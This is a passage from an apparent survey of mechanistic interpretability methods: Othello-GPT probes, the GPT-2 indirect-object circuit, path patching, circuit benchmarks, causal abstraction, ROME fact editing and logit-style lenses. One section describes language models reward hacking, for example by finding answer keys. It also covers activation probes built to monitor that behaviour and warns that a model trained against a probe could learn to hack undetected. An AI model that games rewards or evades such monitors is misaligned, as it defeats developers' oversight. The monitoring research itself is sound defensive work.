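Finding the empty squares is easy, because a square is occupied once its token has appeared. Attention heads in the first layer copy this information forward, and a probe placed immediately after them can tell empty squares from occupied ones with 98.9% accuracy. Working out who owns each disc is harder, and researchers who reverse-engineered Othello-GPT in 2024 concluded that the model probably does it by combining many local rules. For example, one neuron in the second layer responds when the last move was A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4. It pushes the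 representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". The rule does not apply to similar lines elsewhere on the board. It is sometimes wrong because it ignores who owned the discs, and later layers then correct the error.

The same researchers found 610 neurons that respond almost exclusively to arrangements that make one particular move legal. They could not rule out that the model also contains a more general algorithm.

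Local rules are compatible with the probe results, since a collection of rules can still produce an accurate board. The idea that the model always works out the whole board before finding legal moves is harder to reconcile with the evidence. Nanda and colleagues compared the layer at which the probes first got all 64 squares right with the layer at which the model's predictions first matched the legal moves. From about the middle of the game, the predictions were often right at an earlier layer than the probes. Yet editing the board representation still changed the predictions late in the game, with 0.11 errors compared with 1.99 without the edit. The simplest explanation is that the model uses its board representation alongside shortcuts that need only part of it.

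### Does Othello-GPT have a world model?

Legal moves alone are weak evidence that a model represents the state of a game. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, give the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until all are full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a model that picks columns at random will choose a legal move in more than 99% of states without any information about the board.

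Vafa and colleagues proposed two stricter tests that use longer sequences of moves. In the compression test, two sequences lead to the same board, so the model should allow the same continuations after both. In the distinction test, the sequences lead to different boards. If a continuation is legal on only one of them, the model should allow it only after the sequence that leads to that board. They ran both tests on the models that Li and colleagues had trained. The model trained on random games scored 0.98 out of 1 on compression and at least 0.99 on both measures of distinction. The model trained on championship games scored 0 on compression.

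They also replaced a tenth of each model's moves with random legal ones. The random-game model still finished 97% of its games without an illegal move, compared with 5% for the championship model. Nonlinear probes had recovered about 90% of squares from the championship model, so a fairly accurate probe does not guarantee that the model will behave consistently. But these tests used boards from random play, which is very different from the expert games the championship model learned from.

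In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested what models learn from new data. They trained several networks on 20 million Othello games, then fine-tuned them on datasets of 100 examples in which each board had a random label, 0 or 1. A network that generalises from the board should give the same answer for two sequences that lead to the same board, and often different answers for different boards. The pretrained transformer scored 0.70 on the first measure and 0.62 on the second, where 1 is perfect. A transformer with no previous training scored 0.71 and 0.84.

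The transformer was more likely to give the same answer for two different boards if the boards had the same legal moves. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the networks generalise from the set of legal moves more than from the board. When they fine-tuned a network to output the whole board, it often produced a wrong board that had the same legal moves as the true one.

This result conflicts with the claim that learning to predict moves makes the board the model's basis for learning new tasks. The activations could still contain the board, because the test measures how a network changes when it learns something new, while probes and edits measure what it computes now. Other results in the same paper suggest that the networks had learned something useful about the board. For example, pretraining on games raised the transformer's accuracy from 75% to 96% when it learned to judge whether black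 or white had more discs.

Some of the disagreement is about what counts as a world model. According to *MetaOthello* (2026), recent work has settled on defining a world model as an internal representation from which the state of the process behind the data can be reconstructed. Othello-GPT meets this definition. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, reach a similar conclusion for seven language models they trained on Othello. A stricter definition might require one general procedure for updating the board, or consistent use of the board in new tasks, but the evidence for either is weak.

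### Tracing a probe's signal

Researchers can also study which parts of a model produce the signal that a probe detects. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to split a model's activations into features, then removed different groups of them. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model changed the model's output much more often than removing features that mattered only to the probe. Removing the probe-only features changed the probe's prediction but not the model's behaviour.

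Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, traced a linear probe's score back through earlier layers. The score is $S = \theta^\top x$, where $\theta$ is the probe's direction. They replaced each MLP with a transcoder, a sparse network that imitates it, and followed how the transcoders' features contributed to the score. Researchers normally use this method to explain why a model predicts a particular token.

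One experiment used prompts such as a report that quotes an abusive message neutrally. A model might detect the abuse but continue with an ordinary word such as "removed". In the language model Gemma-2-2B, removing the features that contributed only to a toxicity probe reduced the probe's average score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the predicted next token. Removing the features that contributed only to the next token changed the prediction every time, but lowered the probe's average score only to 101.8.

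The separation was less clean for a truthfulness probe. Removing its features changed the next token in a quarter of cases. In a smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B, removing them had almost no effect on the probe's score. The experiment covered only the next token, so the toxicity features might still affect what the model writes later.

### Probes as monitors of reward hacking

For some purposes, it doesn't matter whether the signal causes the behaviour. One is detecting reward hacking, which is when a model gets a high score on a task in a way its developers did not intend, for example by finding the answer key. A signal that reliably accompanies hacking is enough for this, even if it is only a by-product.

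Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes such a monitor. Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of attempts when it ran three leading open-weight models on three sets of agent tasks. To find a signal for it, the researchers used simple artificial coding examples and a method called difference-in-means:

$$d = \bar{x}_{\text{hacking}} - \bar{x}_{\text{not hacking}}$$

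The direction $d$ is the average activation on examples with hacking minus the average on examples without it. A monitor can score new activations by how far they point in this direction. Goodfire reports that its probes worked on data very different from their training examples, and caught cases that a language model reading the chain of thought missed. Reading activations also takes much less compute than having a second model read everything an agent writes.

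The researchers looked at which internet passages activated the direction most strongly. One was about computer processors designed to do well on speed tests even if that made them worse for ordinary use. This suggests that the direction represents something broader than a quirk of the coding examples, such as the idea of gaming a measure.

A monitor still needs the correlation to hold in new situations. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) tested this with three small language models. The researchers trained their monitor on versions of each model whose training data contained either no examples of reward hacking or only examples of it. They then evaluated the monitor on versions whose training data contained between 5% and 90% hacking examples.

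Removing the direction from the activations prevents hacking only if the direction helps to cause the behaviour, so developers who want to use this method need more evidence than a correlation. Training a model to keep its probe score low is also risky, because the model could learn to hack in ways the probe doesn't detect.

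## Patching and the circuit that picks the right name in GPT-2

The edits to Othello-GPT showed that the model uses its representation of the board, but not which components read it. To find the components behind a behaviour, researchers change one part of a model at a time and see how the output changes. The best-known study of this kind, *Interpretability in the Wild* by Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), examines how GPT-2 small completes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to".

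Here the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object, so researchers call the task indirect object identification, or IOI. One way to solve it is to list the names, cross out any that appears twice and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues concluded that GPT-2 small does roughly this, using 26 of its 144 attention heads.

The measure of performance was the logit difference, here the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". It averaged 3.56 across 100,000 sentences. A difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The measure doesn't depend on how likely the model is to output a name at all, so it isolates the choice between the two names.

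### Patching activations and paths

Wang and colleagues paired each IOI sentence with one that had the same structure but three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Paul gave a drink to". Patching activations from the run on the second sentence into the run on the first removes the information about which name to choose but keeps the information that a name should come next.

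Suppose a model has two heads. Head A outputs 1 on the original sentence and 0 on the second. Head B doubles A's output, and the logit difference is the sum of the two heads' outputs, so it is 3 on the original sentence. If we patch A with its output from the second sentence, B's output changes too, and the logit difference falls to 0. This measures A's total effect but does not separate A's direct effect from its effect through B.

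Path patching separates the two. To measure the path from A to B:

1. Run the model on both sentences and record all the activations.
2. Run the original sentence again with A's output from the second sentence, holding every other head at its original output. Record the input that B would now receive.
3. Run the original sentence once more, replace only B's input with the recorded one, and let everything after it respond.

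For the direct path from A to the output, the final residual stream takes the place of B's input.

| What comes from the second sentence | Logit difference | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 + 2 = 3 | 0 |
| A's output, everywhere | 0 + 0 = 0 | 3 |
| A's output, on the direct path only | 0 + 2 = 2 | 1 |
| A's output, on the path through B only | 1 + 0 = 1 | 2 |

The two path effects add up to the total here because this model is linear. In a real transformer they need not.

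### From the repeated name to the answer

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output, first patching the direct path from each head to the logits at the final word, "to". Patching caused a large drop for three heads: 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0. The first number is the layer and the second is the head, both counted from zero. On average, these heads put 59% of their attention on the right name. They also used the weights to calculate what each head would write if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Wang and colleagues called these three heads name movers.

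The researchers then asked why the name movers attend to "Mary" instead of "John". Using path patching into the name movers' query vectors, they identified four earlier heads. Patching these heads made the name movers attend more to the first "John", so the researchers concluded that the heads suppress attention to the subject and called them S-inhibition heads. These heads read from the position of the second "John", where still earlier heads have written information that the name is a repeat.

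| Type of head | Heads | Active at | Attends to | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | First "John" | Records that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Second "John" | First "John" | Signals a repeat and its position |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Second "John" | "went" | Signals a repeat and its position |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | "to" | Second "John" | Steers name movers away from "John" |
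| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | "to" | "Mary" | Raises the logit for "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | "to" | "Mary" | Lowers the logit for "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | Eight heads in layers 9 to 11 | "to" | Varies | Replaces name movers if they fail |

Induction heads usually continue a repeated pattern. For example, after "John went" and a second "John", they would predict "went". In this circuit, their output instead points to the first "John", so a description of a head based on one setting is incomplete.

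The S-inhibition heads could be passing on the repeated name, its position or both. Wang and colleagues distinguished these possibilities by patching in the heads' outputs from sentences with different names, or with the positions of the two names swapped.

| Name signal | Original position signal | Swapped position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Swapped | 1.77 | −3.16 |

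Both signals matter, but position matters more. If $S_{\text{pos}}$ is 1 for the original position and −1 for the swapped one, and $S_{\text{tok}}$ is 1, 0 or −1 for the three rows, the results fit

$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\,S_{\text{tok}}$$

with an average error of 7% of the original logit difference. With both signals swapped, the model prefers "John" almost as strongly as it had preferred "Mary".

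If the model finds the answer by avoiding repeated names, repeating the correct name, "Mary", should cause more errors. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle of the prompt. The model then rated the wrong name as more likely 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence was about John instead, the rate was 0.4%.

The circuit contains only attention heads, but the model also needs its later MLPs for the task. When the researchers ablated all the MLPs after the first, the average logit difference fell to −1.1. They did not explain what these MLPs do.

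### Three tests of a circuit

Wang and colleagues tested the circuit by ablating everything outside it, replacing each head's output with its average over the three-name sentences. Here $F(C)$ is the average logit difference when only the circuit $C$ is intact, $M$ is the whole model, and $C \setminus K$ is the circuit with the heads in $K$ ablated as well.

$$\text{Faithfulness:}\quad |F(M) - F(C)| \text{ is small}$$

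$$\text{Completeness:}\quad |F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)| \text{ is small for every } K \subseteq C$$

$$\text{Minimality:}\quad |F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)| \text{ is large for some } K, \text{ for each head } v$$

On faithfulness, the difference was 0.46, so the circuit recovered 87% of the model's logit difference.

The completeness test detects circuits that work but leave out part of the mechanism. For example, a model might have two identical circuits, either of which is enough to produce the answer. The first circuit alone would be perfectly faithful, but ablating it would leave nothing of the explanation, while the model would still answer correctly using the second. The IOI circuit passed when the researchers removed random sets of heads or all the heads of one type, but failed when they searched for the most damaging sets. In the worst case, the circuit's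 logit difference was 3.09 away from the model's, or 87% of the original logit difference. The researchers could not interpret the sets they found.

The minimality test checks whether every head is needed. For example, with the other three S-inhibition heads ablated, removing head 7.9 lowered the logit difference from 0.92 to 0.24. Each of the 26 heads changed the result by at least 1% of the model's score in at least one such comparison, although several changed it by little more than that.

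A smaller circuit without the backup or negative name movers differed from the model by only 0.1, so it was more faithful than the full circuit. But it was much easier to show that the smaller circuit was incomplete. Choosing circuits by faithfulness alone would have favoured it, even though it left out more of the mechanism.

### Backup heads

When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads took over, including some that had contributed little before. The researchers suspected that this came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, but they did not test the idea.

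Backup heads make single ablations misleading. Someone who removed the name movers and saw a 5% drop could conclude that these heads hardly matter, even though they normally produce most of the answer. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, compare this to a standard puzzle about causation. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock breaks it first. Without her throw, the bottle would still have broken, because Billy's rock would have hit it.

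Their solution is to hold some later components at their original values so that these cannot compensate. They scored the name movers and the backups by how much the logit difference fell after patching. By the ordinary measure, the backups scored 0.74 and the name movers 0.14. When they averaged over different choices of later heads to hold fixed, the name movers scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60. Path patching also holds the other heads fixed, which is why Wang and colleagues found the name movers first.

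Both measurements are correct. Researchers can hold the backups fixed to see how the model normally gets its answer, or let them respond to see what would happen if someone removed the name movers. The second measurement matters more to a developer who wants to disable a behaviour.

### How the score depends on the ablation

The 87% figure also depends on how the researchers ran the test. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, kept the circuit the same and varied the test. The score fell when they replaced activations with values from a single three-name sentence instead of an average, and when they ablated heads at every word, including words where those heads are active in the circuit. Scores were higher for sentences that name the subject first ("John and Mary went") than for those that name it second.

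Ablating connections between components instead of whole components raised the score substantially. When Miller and colleagues did this at the specific positions in the circuit, the median score was well over 100%, so the circuit's output favored the right name more strongly than the full model's did. This is a problem for the original account because this version of the test most closely matches the hypothesis of Wang and colleagues, who described their circuit in terms of connections and positions.

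The circuit's score also depends on whether the percentage is calculated before or after averaging. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4 on one sentence and 1 on another, while the circuit's is 2 on both. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's average gives 80%. Calculating the percentage for each sentence first gives 50% and 200%, which average to 125%. Wang and colleagues used the first method, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores with the second. Scores for individual sentences also varied widely, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent, so the circuit matches the model on average but not on many of the sentences.

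Some of these choices change which behavior the circuit is meant to explain. Replacing activations with their averages over three-name sentences preserves the information that a name should come next, so the circuit only needs the parts that determine which name. Replacing them with zeros removes that information too, so the circuit would also need the parts that make the model output a name.

Miller and colleagues demonstrated this with a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, which calculates the share of letters so far that are "x". One connection carries only each letter's position. Positions are the same for every input, so replacing them with values from another input changes nothing, and the connection can be left out of the circuit. Setting them to zero breaks the program, so under that ablation the circuit must include the connection. The correct circuit therefore depends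 on which ablation is used.

The sentences used to find a circuit also affect how well it scores. In one experiment in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), a circuit found on sentences that name the subject second scored 0.87 on those sentences and 0.54 on sentences that name it first. A circuit found on sentences that name the subject first scored 0.94 and 0.93 on the two kinds of sentence.

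### Searching for circuits automatically

Finding the IOI circuit took a lot of manual work, and researchers have since automated much of the search. ACDC, an algorithm from 2023, starts at the output and works backwards, ablating each connection in turn and discarding those that make little difference. This requires a separate run for every connection. Attribution patching is faster because it estimates all the effects at once from a gradient:

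$$\text{effect of patching } a \approx (a_{\text{new}} - a_{\text{orig}}) \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}$$

Here $a$ is an activation and $m$ is the logit difference. The estimate can be badly wrong where the gradient changes between the two values of $a$, as it did for the function that levelled off in the section on input attribution. Integrated gradients is the remedy here too.

To compare such methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, built a benchmark with four tasks, including IOI, and four language models. Each method ranks a model's connections, and the benchmark tests circuits of different sizes. Let $f(C_k)$ be the faithfulness of the circuit that contains a fraction $k$ of the connections, scaled so that 0 matches a fully ablated model and 1 matches the intact one. The benchmark has two scores:

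$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

CPR rewards circuits that do well on the task, so higher is better. CMD measures how far the circuits are from the model in either direction, so lower is better. These are the CMD scores for IOI:

| Method | GPT-2 small | Qwen-2.5 0.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.02 | 0.49 |
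| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Attribution patching with integrated gradients | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Learned mask over all connections | 0.03 | 0.03 |

Exact patching did much worse than its approximation on Qwen. Mueller and colleagues suggest that this may be because they ran exact patching on fewer examples, since it is so slow. They also point out that it measures each connection separately, which may not predict what happens when many are ablated together. But the approximations also have this weakness.

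*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that later entries improved on these results by discarding connections whose estimated effect changed sign between samples, and by averaging the rankings of several methods. For IOI on GPT-2, the averaged ranking had a CPR of 2.43, compared with 1.85 for attribution patching with integrated gradients. Both had a CMD of 0.03, so the higher CPR did not mean a closer match to the model.

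The method in *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) took first place on the leaderboard with an average CPR of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. At each training step, it picks a random circuit size, keeps roughly that many of the highest-ranked components and adjusts the ranking to preserve the model's original answer. But circuits that matched the model at every size would have a CPR of about 1, so a score of 5.6 means that many of the circuits favour the right answer far more strongly than the model does. Arora and colleagues themselves criticise the measure because overshooting at some sizes can hide failures at others, and because large circuits dominate the score. Even a random ranking gets about 0.25 just from the circuits that contain more than half of the components.

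Vaidyanathan and colleagues added two measures. The first is how much performance the model loses when the circuit is removed. The second subtracts the average damage to other tasks from that loss, because removing a circuit made of general-purpose heads would harm every task. Their search method scores sets of components together, which lets it detect backups. On the benchmark's public test data, it beat the released Matryoshka circuits on both new measures and on CMD. These results are more informative than the CPR ranking for explaining how a model works.

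### Testing what a component represents

All of these scores indicate where a computation happens. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) points out that explaining what the components do still largely depends on human analysis. A claim that a component represents something specific needs a stricter test.

Causal abstraction tests whether a simple program describes what a network computes. The researcher writes the program, matches each of its variables to part of the network, and makes the same change to a variable and its matching part. If the match is right, the program should predict the network's new output. The intervention that refuted the two-step explanation of the three-digit network was a test of this kind.

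In an example from Mueller and colleagues, an addition program carries a 1 for 17 + 25 and a 0 for 30 + 47. If we copy the carry from the second sum into the first, the program outputs 32 instead of 42. If a network represents the carry in a particular place, it should also output 32 when we copy the activation at that place from the second sum into the first. These swaps are called interchange interventions, and the usual score is the proportion of swaps for which the program and the network give the same answer.

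A variable may correspond to a direction spread across many neurons. Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for such directions by training:

$$h' = h_{\text{base}} + PP^\top (h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}})$$

The columns of $P$ are perpendicular unit vectors. The formula replaces the part of the activation along those directions with its value from the other input and leaves the rest unchanged. Training adjusts $P$ so that the network's output after the swap matches the program's.

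DAS generally did best in the benchmark. Features from sparse autoencoders, which split activations without using the program, did no better than individual neurons. For the carry, DAS predicted 65% of Llama-3.1 8B's answers at the best layer, while copying the whole activation predicted 45%. Results for Gemma-2 2B were at chance. These models may not carry digits as people do, or they may represent the carry in a form that directions cannot capture.

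The benchmark also tested whether the S-inhibition heads carry the position and name signals in separate places. The best match using whole heads put position in heads 7.3, 7.9 and 8.6, and the name in head 8.10. DAS reduced the mean squared error of the predicted logit difference from 2.45 to 2.20 for position, and from 2.82 to 2.08 for the name. Even with an error of 2.20, predictions were typically off by about 1.5, which is large compared with the original logit difference of 3.56.

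Causal scrubbing, developed at Redwood Research, tests a hypothesis by replacing activations with ones from other inputs that are equivalent under the hypothesis. If it is true, the model's performance should stay the same. For example, if S-inhibition heads pass on only the position of the repeated name, their outputs from any sentence with the same positions should work equally well. Wang and colleagues in effect ran this test when they patched with random names. The logit difference fell from 3.55 to 2.45, so the hypothesis is incomplete.

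The full method also treats each path through the model separately. If two later heads read the output of the same earlier head, each can receive that output from a different sentence. This catches hidden dependencies, but the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, and Miller and colleagues note that the test is often impractical.

In a comparison on the Alignment Forum, Erik Jenner and colleagues show that causal scrubbing and interchange interventions each accept some hypotheses that the other rejects. Causal scrubbing compares average outputs, so errors in opposite directions can cancel. Both methods check only the final output, so they can accept a program with steps the network doesn't perform, as long as those steps never affect the result. Flexible maps between program and network make it even easier for a wrong program to pass.

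### When a part does more than the whole

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes another problem with training a direction to change the output. The direction can combine two parts of an activation: one that correlates with the feature but is disconnected from the output, and a dormant one that can affect the output but does not normally vary with the feature.

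Suppose an activation has two coordinates $(u, w)$ and the output is $w$. The feature changes $u$ from −1 to 1, but $w$ is always 0. The base activation is $(-1, 0)$ and the source is $(1, 0)$. Copying the whole activation leaves the output at 0, because this part of the network does not pass the feature on. Now copy only the part along the diagonal direction $d = (1,1)/\sqrt{2}$:

$$h' = (-1, 0) + d\,d^\top (2, 0) = (-1,0) + (1,1) = (0, 1)$$

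The output rises to 1. The difference in $u$ has changed $w$ to a value it never has on real inputs. Someone who saw only this result would conclude that the diagonal direction carries the feature to the output.

Wu and colleagues disputed this interpretation in a 2024 reply. They argued that intuitive and desirable explanations can also count as illusions under this definition, and that the cases found in practice were artefacts of how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions.

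More recent work supports part of each position. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) proved that when an activation is split into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching the parts approximately add up to the effect of patching the whole. In the example, copying along the other diagonal, $(1,-1)/\sqrt{2}$, changes the output by −1, which cancels the first effect. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole when the other parts change the output in the opposite direction, whether or not that part represents the feature.

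Tanyel and Ayvaz found that this is common with DAS. On a film-review task in Qwen2.5-0.5B, they trained a direction in the final state before the output. Swapping the part along that direction moved the answer three times as far as copying the entire state, which at that point is equivalent to replacing the input. The usual training objective rewards ever larger effects. When they instead trained the direction to match the effect of replacing the input, most of the excess disappeared across fourteen models. The usual objective also produced effects at places where copying the whole state had no significant effect. Researchers using DAS can check for these inflated effects by copying the whole activation at the same place, which requires no training.

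## Locating a stored fact and reading it out layer by layer

In the IOI task, the answer is in the prompt, and the model only has to choose between two names. But a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" doesn't include "Seattle", so the model has to get the word from its weights. Researchers have tried to find where in the network this happens and to read what the activations contain at each layer.

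### Causal tracing

The IOI experiments took a working run of the model and broke one part of it. Causal tracing, which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced, starts with a broken run and repairs one part. It uses three runs:

1. Run the model on the prompt and record all the activations.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle", so that the model can no longer identify it.
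3. Repeat the noisy run, but put back the original activation at one token and one layer, and let everything after it respond.

The effect of restoring an activation $h$ is the resulting rise in the probability of the right answer:

$$\text{effect of } h = P(\text{Seattle} \mid \text{noise},\ h \text{ restored}) - P(\text{Seattle} \mid \text{noise})$$

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which noise lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. If restoring one activation brings the probability back up, that activation carries information about the Space Needle that later layers can use.

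Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. Noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 of those points. States at the end of the prompt also had large effects in the last layers, as expected, because the model makes its prediction there. The effect at the subject was a new finding. Each token in the model can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the state at "Needle" cannot depend on the later words "is in the city of". The model must therefore retrieve information about the Space Needle before it processes the part of the prompt that specifies a city.

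Most of this effect came from the MLPs. At the last subject token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. When the researchers held that token's MLP outputs at their noisy values, restoring a state in the lowest layers no longer helped, but restoring one in the higher layers still did. They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall properties of the subject, and that attention later copies these to the end of the prompt.

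### Rewriting a fact

To test this idea, Meng and colleagues developed ROME, a method that changes a fact by editing only the MLP's second matrix, $W$. This matrix turns the neuron activations $k$ into the MLP's output, $v = Wk$. ROME treats $W$ as a memory that stores the value $v$ under the key $k$.

Suppose we want the model to place the Space Needle in Paris. The key $k_*$ is the average list of neuron activations at the last token of "Space Needle" in 50 short random contexts. An optimiser then searches for a value $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris" without changing its other predictions about what the Space Needle is. The new matrix is

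$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

Multiplying the edited weight matrix by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. The matrix $C$, estimated from Wikipedia text, describes which keys are common, and including it in the edit minimizes the disturbance to other stored values.

On a standard set of 10,000 facts, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer 99.8% of the time after a ROME edit, up from 22.2%. Meng and colleagues took ROME's success as confirmation that MLPs in the middle layers store facts.

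### Where a fact is and where an edit works

If causal tracing finds where a fact is stored, edits should work best at the layers where tracing shows the largest effect. Hase and colleagues tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, completes correctly. They applied ROME at nine layers and scored each edit by how much it raised the probability of the new answer, as a share of the largest possible rise. They measured how much of the variance in these scores they could predict.

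| Predictor | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Tracing effect at the edited layer | 1.6% |
| Choice of layer | 94.7% |
| Both | 94.8% |

One reason for this result is that ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues found similar results with other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across all these tests, the choice of layer explained an average of 58.5% of the variance, and tracing added at most 3.2 points. For many facts, the tracing effect peaked in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, yet edits to layers 4 to 9 could still change them.

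Suppose three layers add 0, 4 and 0 to a model's preference for "Seattle" over "Paris". Tracing would identify the second layer, since it is the only one that contributes. But an edit that subtracts 10 at any of the three layers would bring the total to −6, and the model would answer "Paris".

Causal tracing shows where the model carries usable information about the fact during a run, while editing shows where a new signal can outweigh everything the other layers contribute. Hase and colleagues hypothesize that ROME overrides the original fact in this way. This is somewhat surprising, because rearranging a transformer's layers usually does a lot of damage, which suggests that it matters where information enters the residual stream.

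If this is right, a successful edit is weak evidence that the edited layer stored the fact. Many studies have relied on such evidence. The tracing results were still useful for choosing which token to edit at, since ROME works better on average at the subject's last token than elsewhere.

### Blocking attention

Tracing also doesn't show how the information gets from the subject to the end of the prompt. Only attention can move information between positions. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) therefore blocked attention between chosen positions by setting the attention scores to minus infinity, which the softmax turns into weights of zero.

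"Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models" uses prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", where the subject is "Beats Music" and the answer is "Apple". Blocking attention from the last position to the subject in the middle and upper layers reduced the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words, which specify what is being asked about the subject, reduced it by 35% to 45%, and the layers where this mattered most came earlier. The last position therefore receives information about the question first and about the subject afterwards.

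Geva and colleagues also examined what information the model's state at the subject contained by that point. They converted the state at the subject's last token into a ranked list of words and checked how many of the top 50 appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. In the upper layers, close to half did. For "Iron Man", the list included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark". Switching off the early MLPs at that token reduced the share of related words by about 88%, while switching off attention reduced it by less than 30%.

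The state at the subject therefore contains many facts, and the model selects one mainly through its attention heads. In 68% of prompts, the top word in the output of at least one attention layer was the model's final answer, compared with 31% for MLPs. On average, the answer ranked about 1,000th in the subject's state just before a head made it first, so the heads were not just copying the most prominent word.

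For 30% of these extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39% in GPT-J, the weights of a single attention head already linked the subject's name to the answer. The early MLPs supply facts about the subject, but later attention heads also seem to store some of the same associations in their weights, so a fact may not have a single location.

Blocking also has a weakness, because information may already have moved between the two positions at an earlier layer. Geva and colleagues reduced this problem by blocking at several adjacent layers at once. The account may not hold for every model. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that in Qwen-based models, early attention layers contribute more than MLPs at the last subject token.

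### The logit lens and the tuned lens

To turn the subject's state into words, Geva and colleagues used the logit lens, which dates from a 2020 blog post. It takes the residual stream at an intermediate layer and treats it as if it were the final one:

$$\mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\bigl(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)\bigr)$$

$W_U$ is the unembedding matrix, and norm is the model's final normalisation step. The logit lens needs no training, but it assumes that a direction means the same thing at every layer. This approximation is reasonable near the end of the network but poor earlier. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Furman and colleagues, 2023) reports that the logit lens produced nothing interpretable before layer 21 in GPT-Neo-2.7B.

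Belrose and colleagues' alternative to the logit lens, the tuned lens, first passes the activation through a linear map and adds a constant vector. It has a separate map for each layer, trained so that the lens's output matches the model's final prediction. They found that its predictions had substantially lower perplexity than the logit lens's, meaning that they gave the actual next token a higher probability. They also found that the features with the most influence on the lens's output influenced the model's output.

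The tuned lens is good at showing what the model will probably output, but this makes it less suitable for finding intermediate steps. For example, given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the state at some layer may represent "spider". If the model usually goes on to answer "8", training favors showing "8" at that layer, so the lens can miss the "spider" step.

### The Jacobian lens

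*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) replaced this training with a causal measurement. Its Jacobian lens, or J-lens, estimates how a small change to an activation would affect the model's output, either immediately or later in the text. The work comes from Anthropic, and most of the experiments use Claude Sonnet 4.5.

A Jacobian is a matrix that records how much each number in one vector changes when each number in another changes slightly. Here it relates $h_{\ell,t}$, the stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, to $z_s$, the final stream at position $s$, which is either the same position or a later one. The lens averages this matrix over positions and over 1,000 prompts:

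$$J_\ell = \underset{\text{prompts},\ s \ge t}{\mathrm{mean}}\ \frac{\partial z_s}{\partial h_{\ell,t}} \qquad \mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\bigl(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\bigr)$$

If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, this becomes the logit lens.

The averaging matters because a direction can have different effects in different contexts. Suppose that a small push along the direction for "spider" changes two logits as follows:

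| What the prompt requires | Change for "spider" | Change for "8" |
|---|---|---|
| Counting the animal's legs | 0 | 3 |
| Naming the animal | 3 | 0 |
| Telling a story about the animal | 3 | 0 |
| Average | 2 | 1 |

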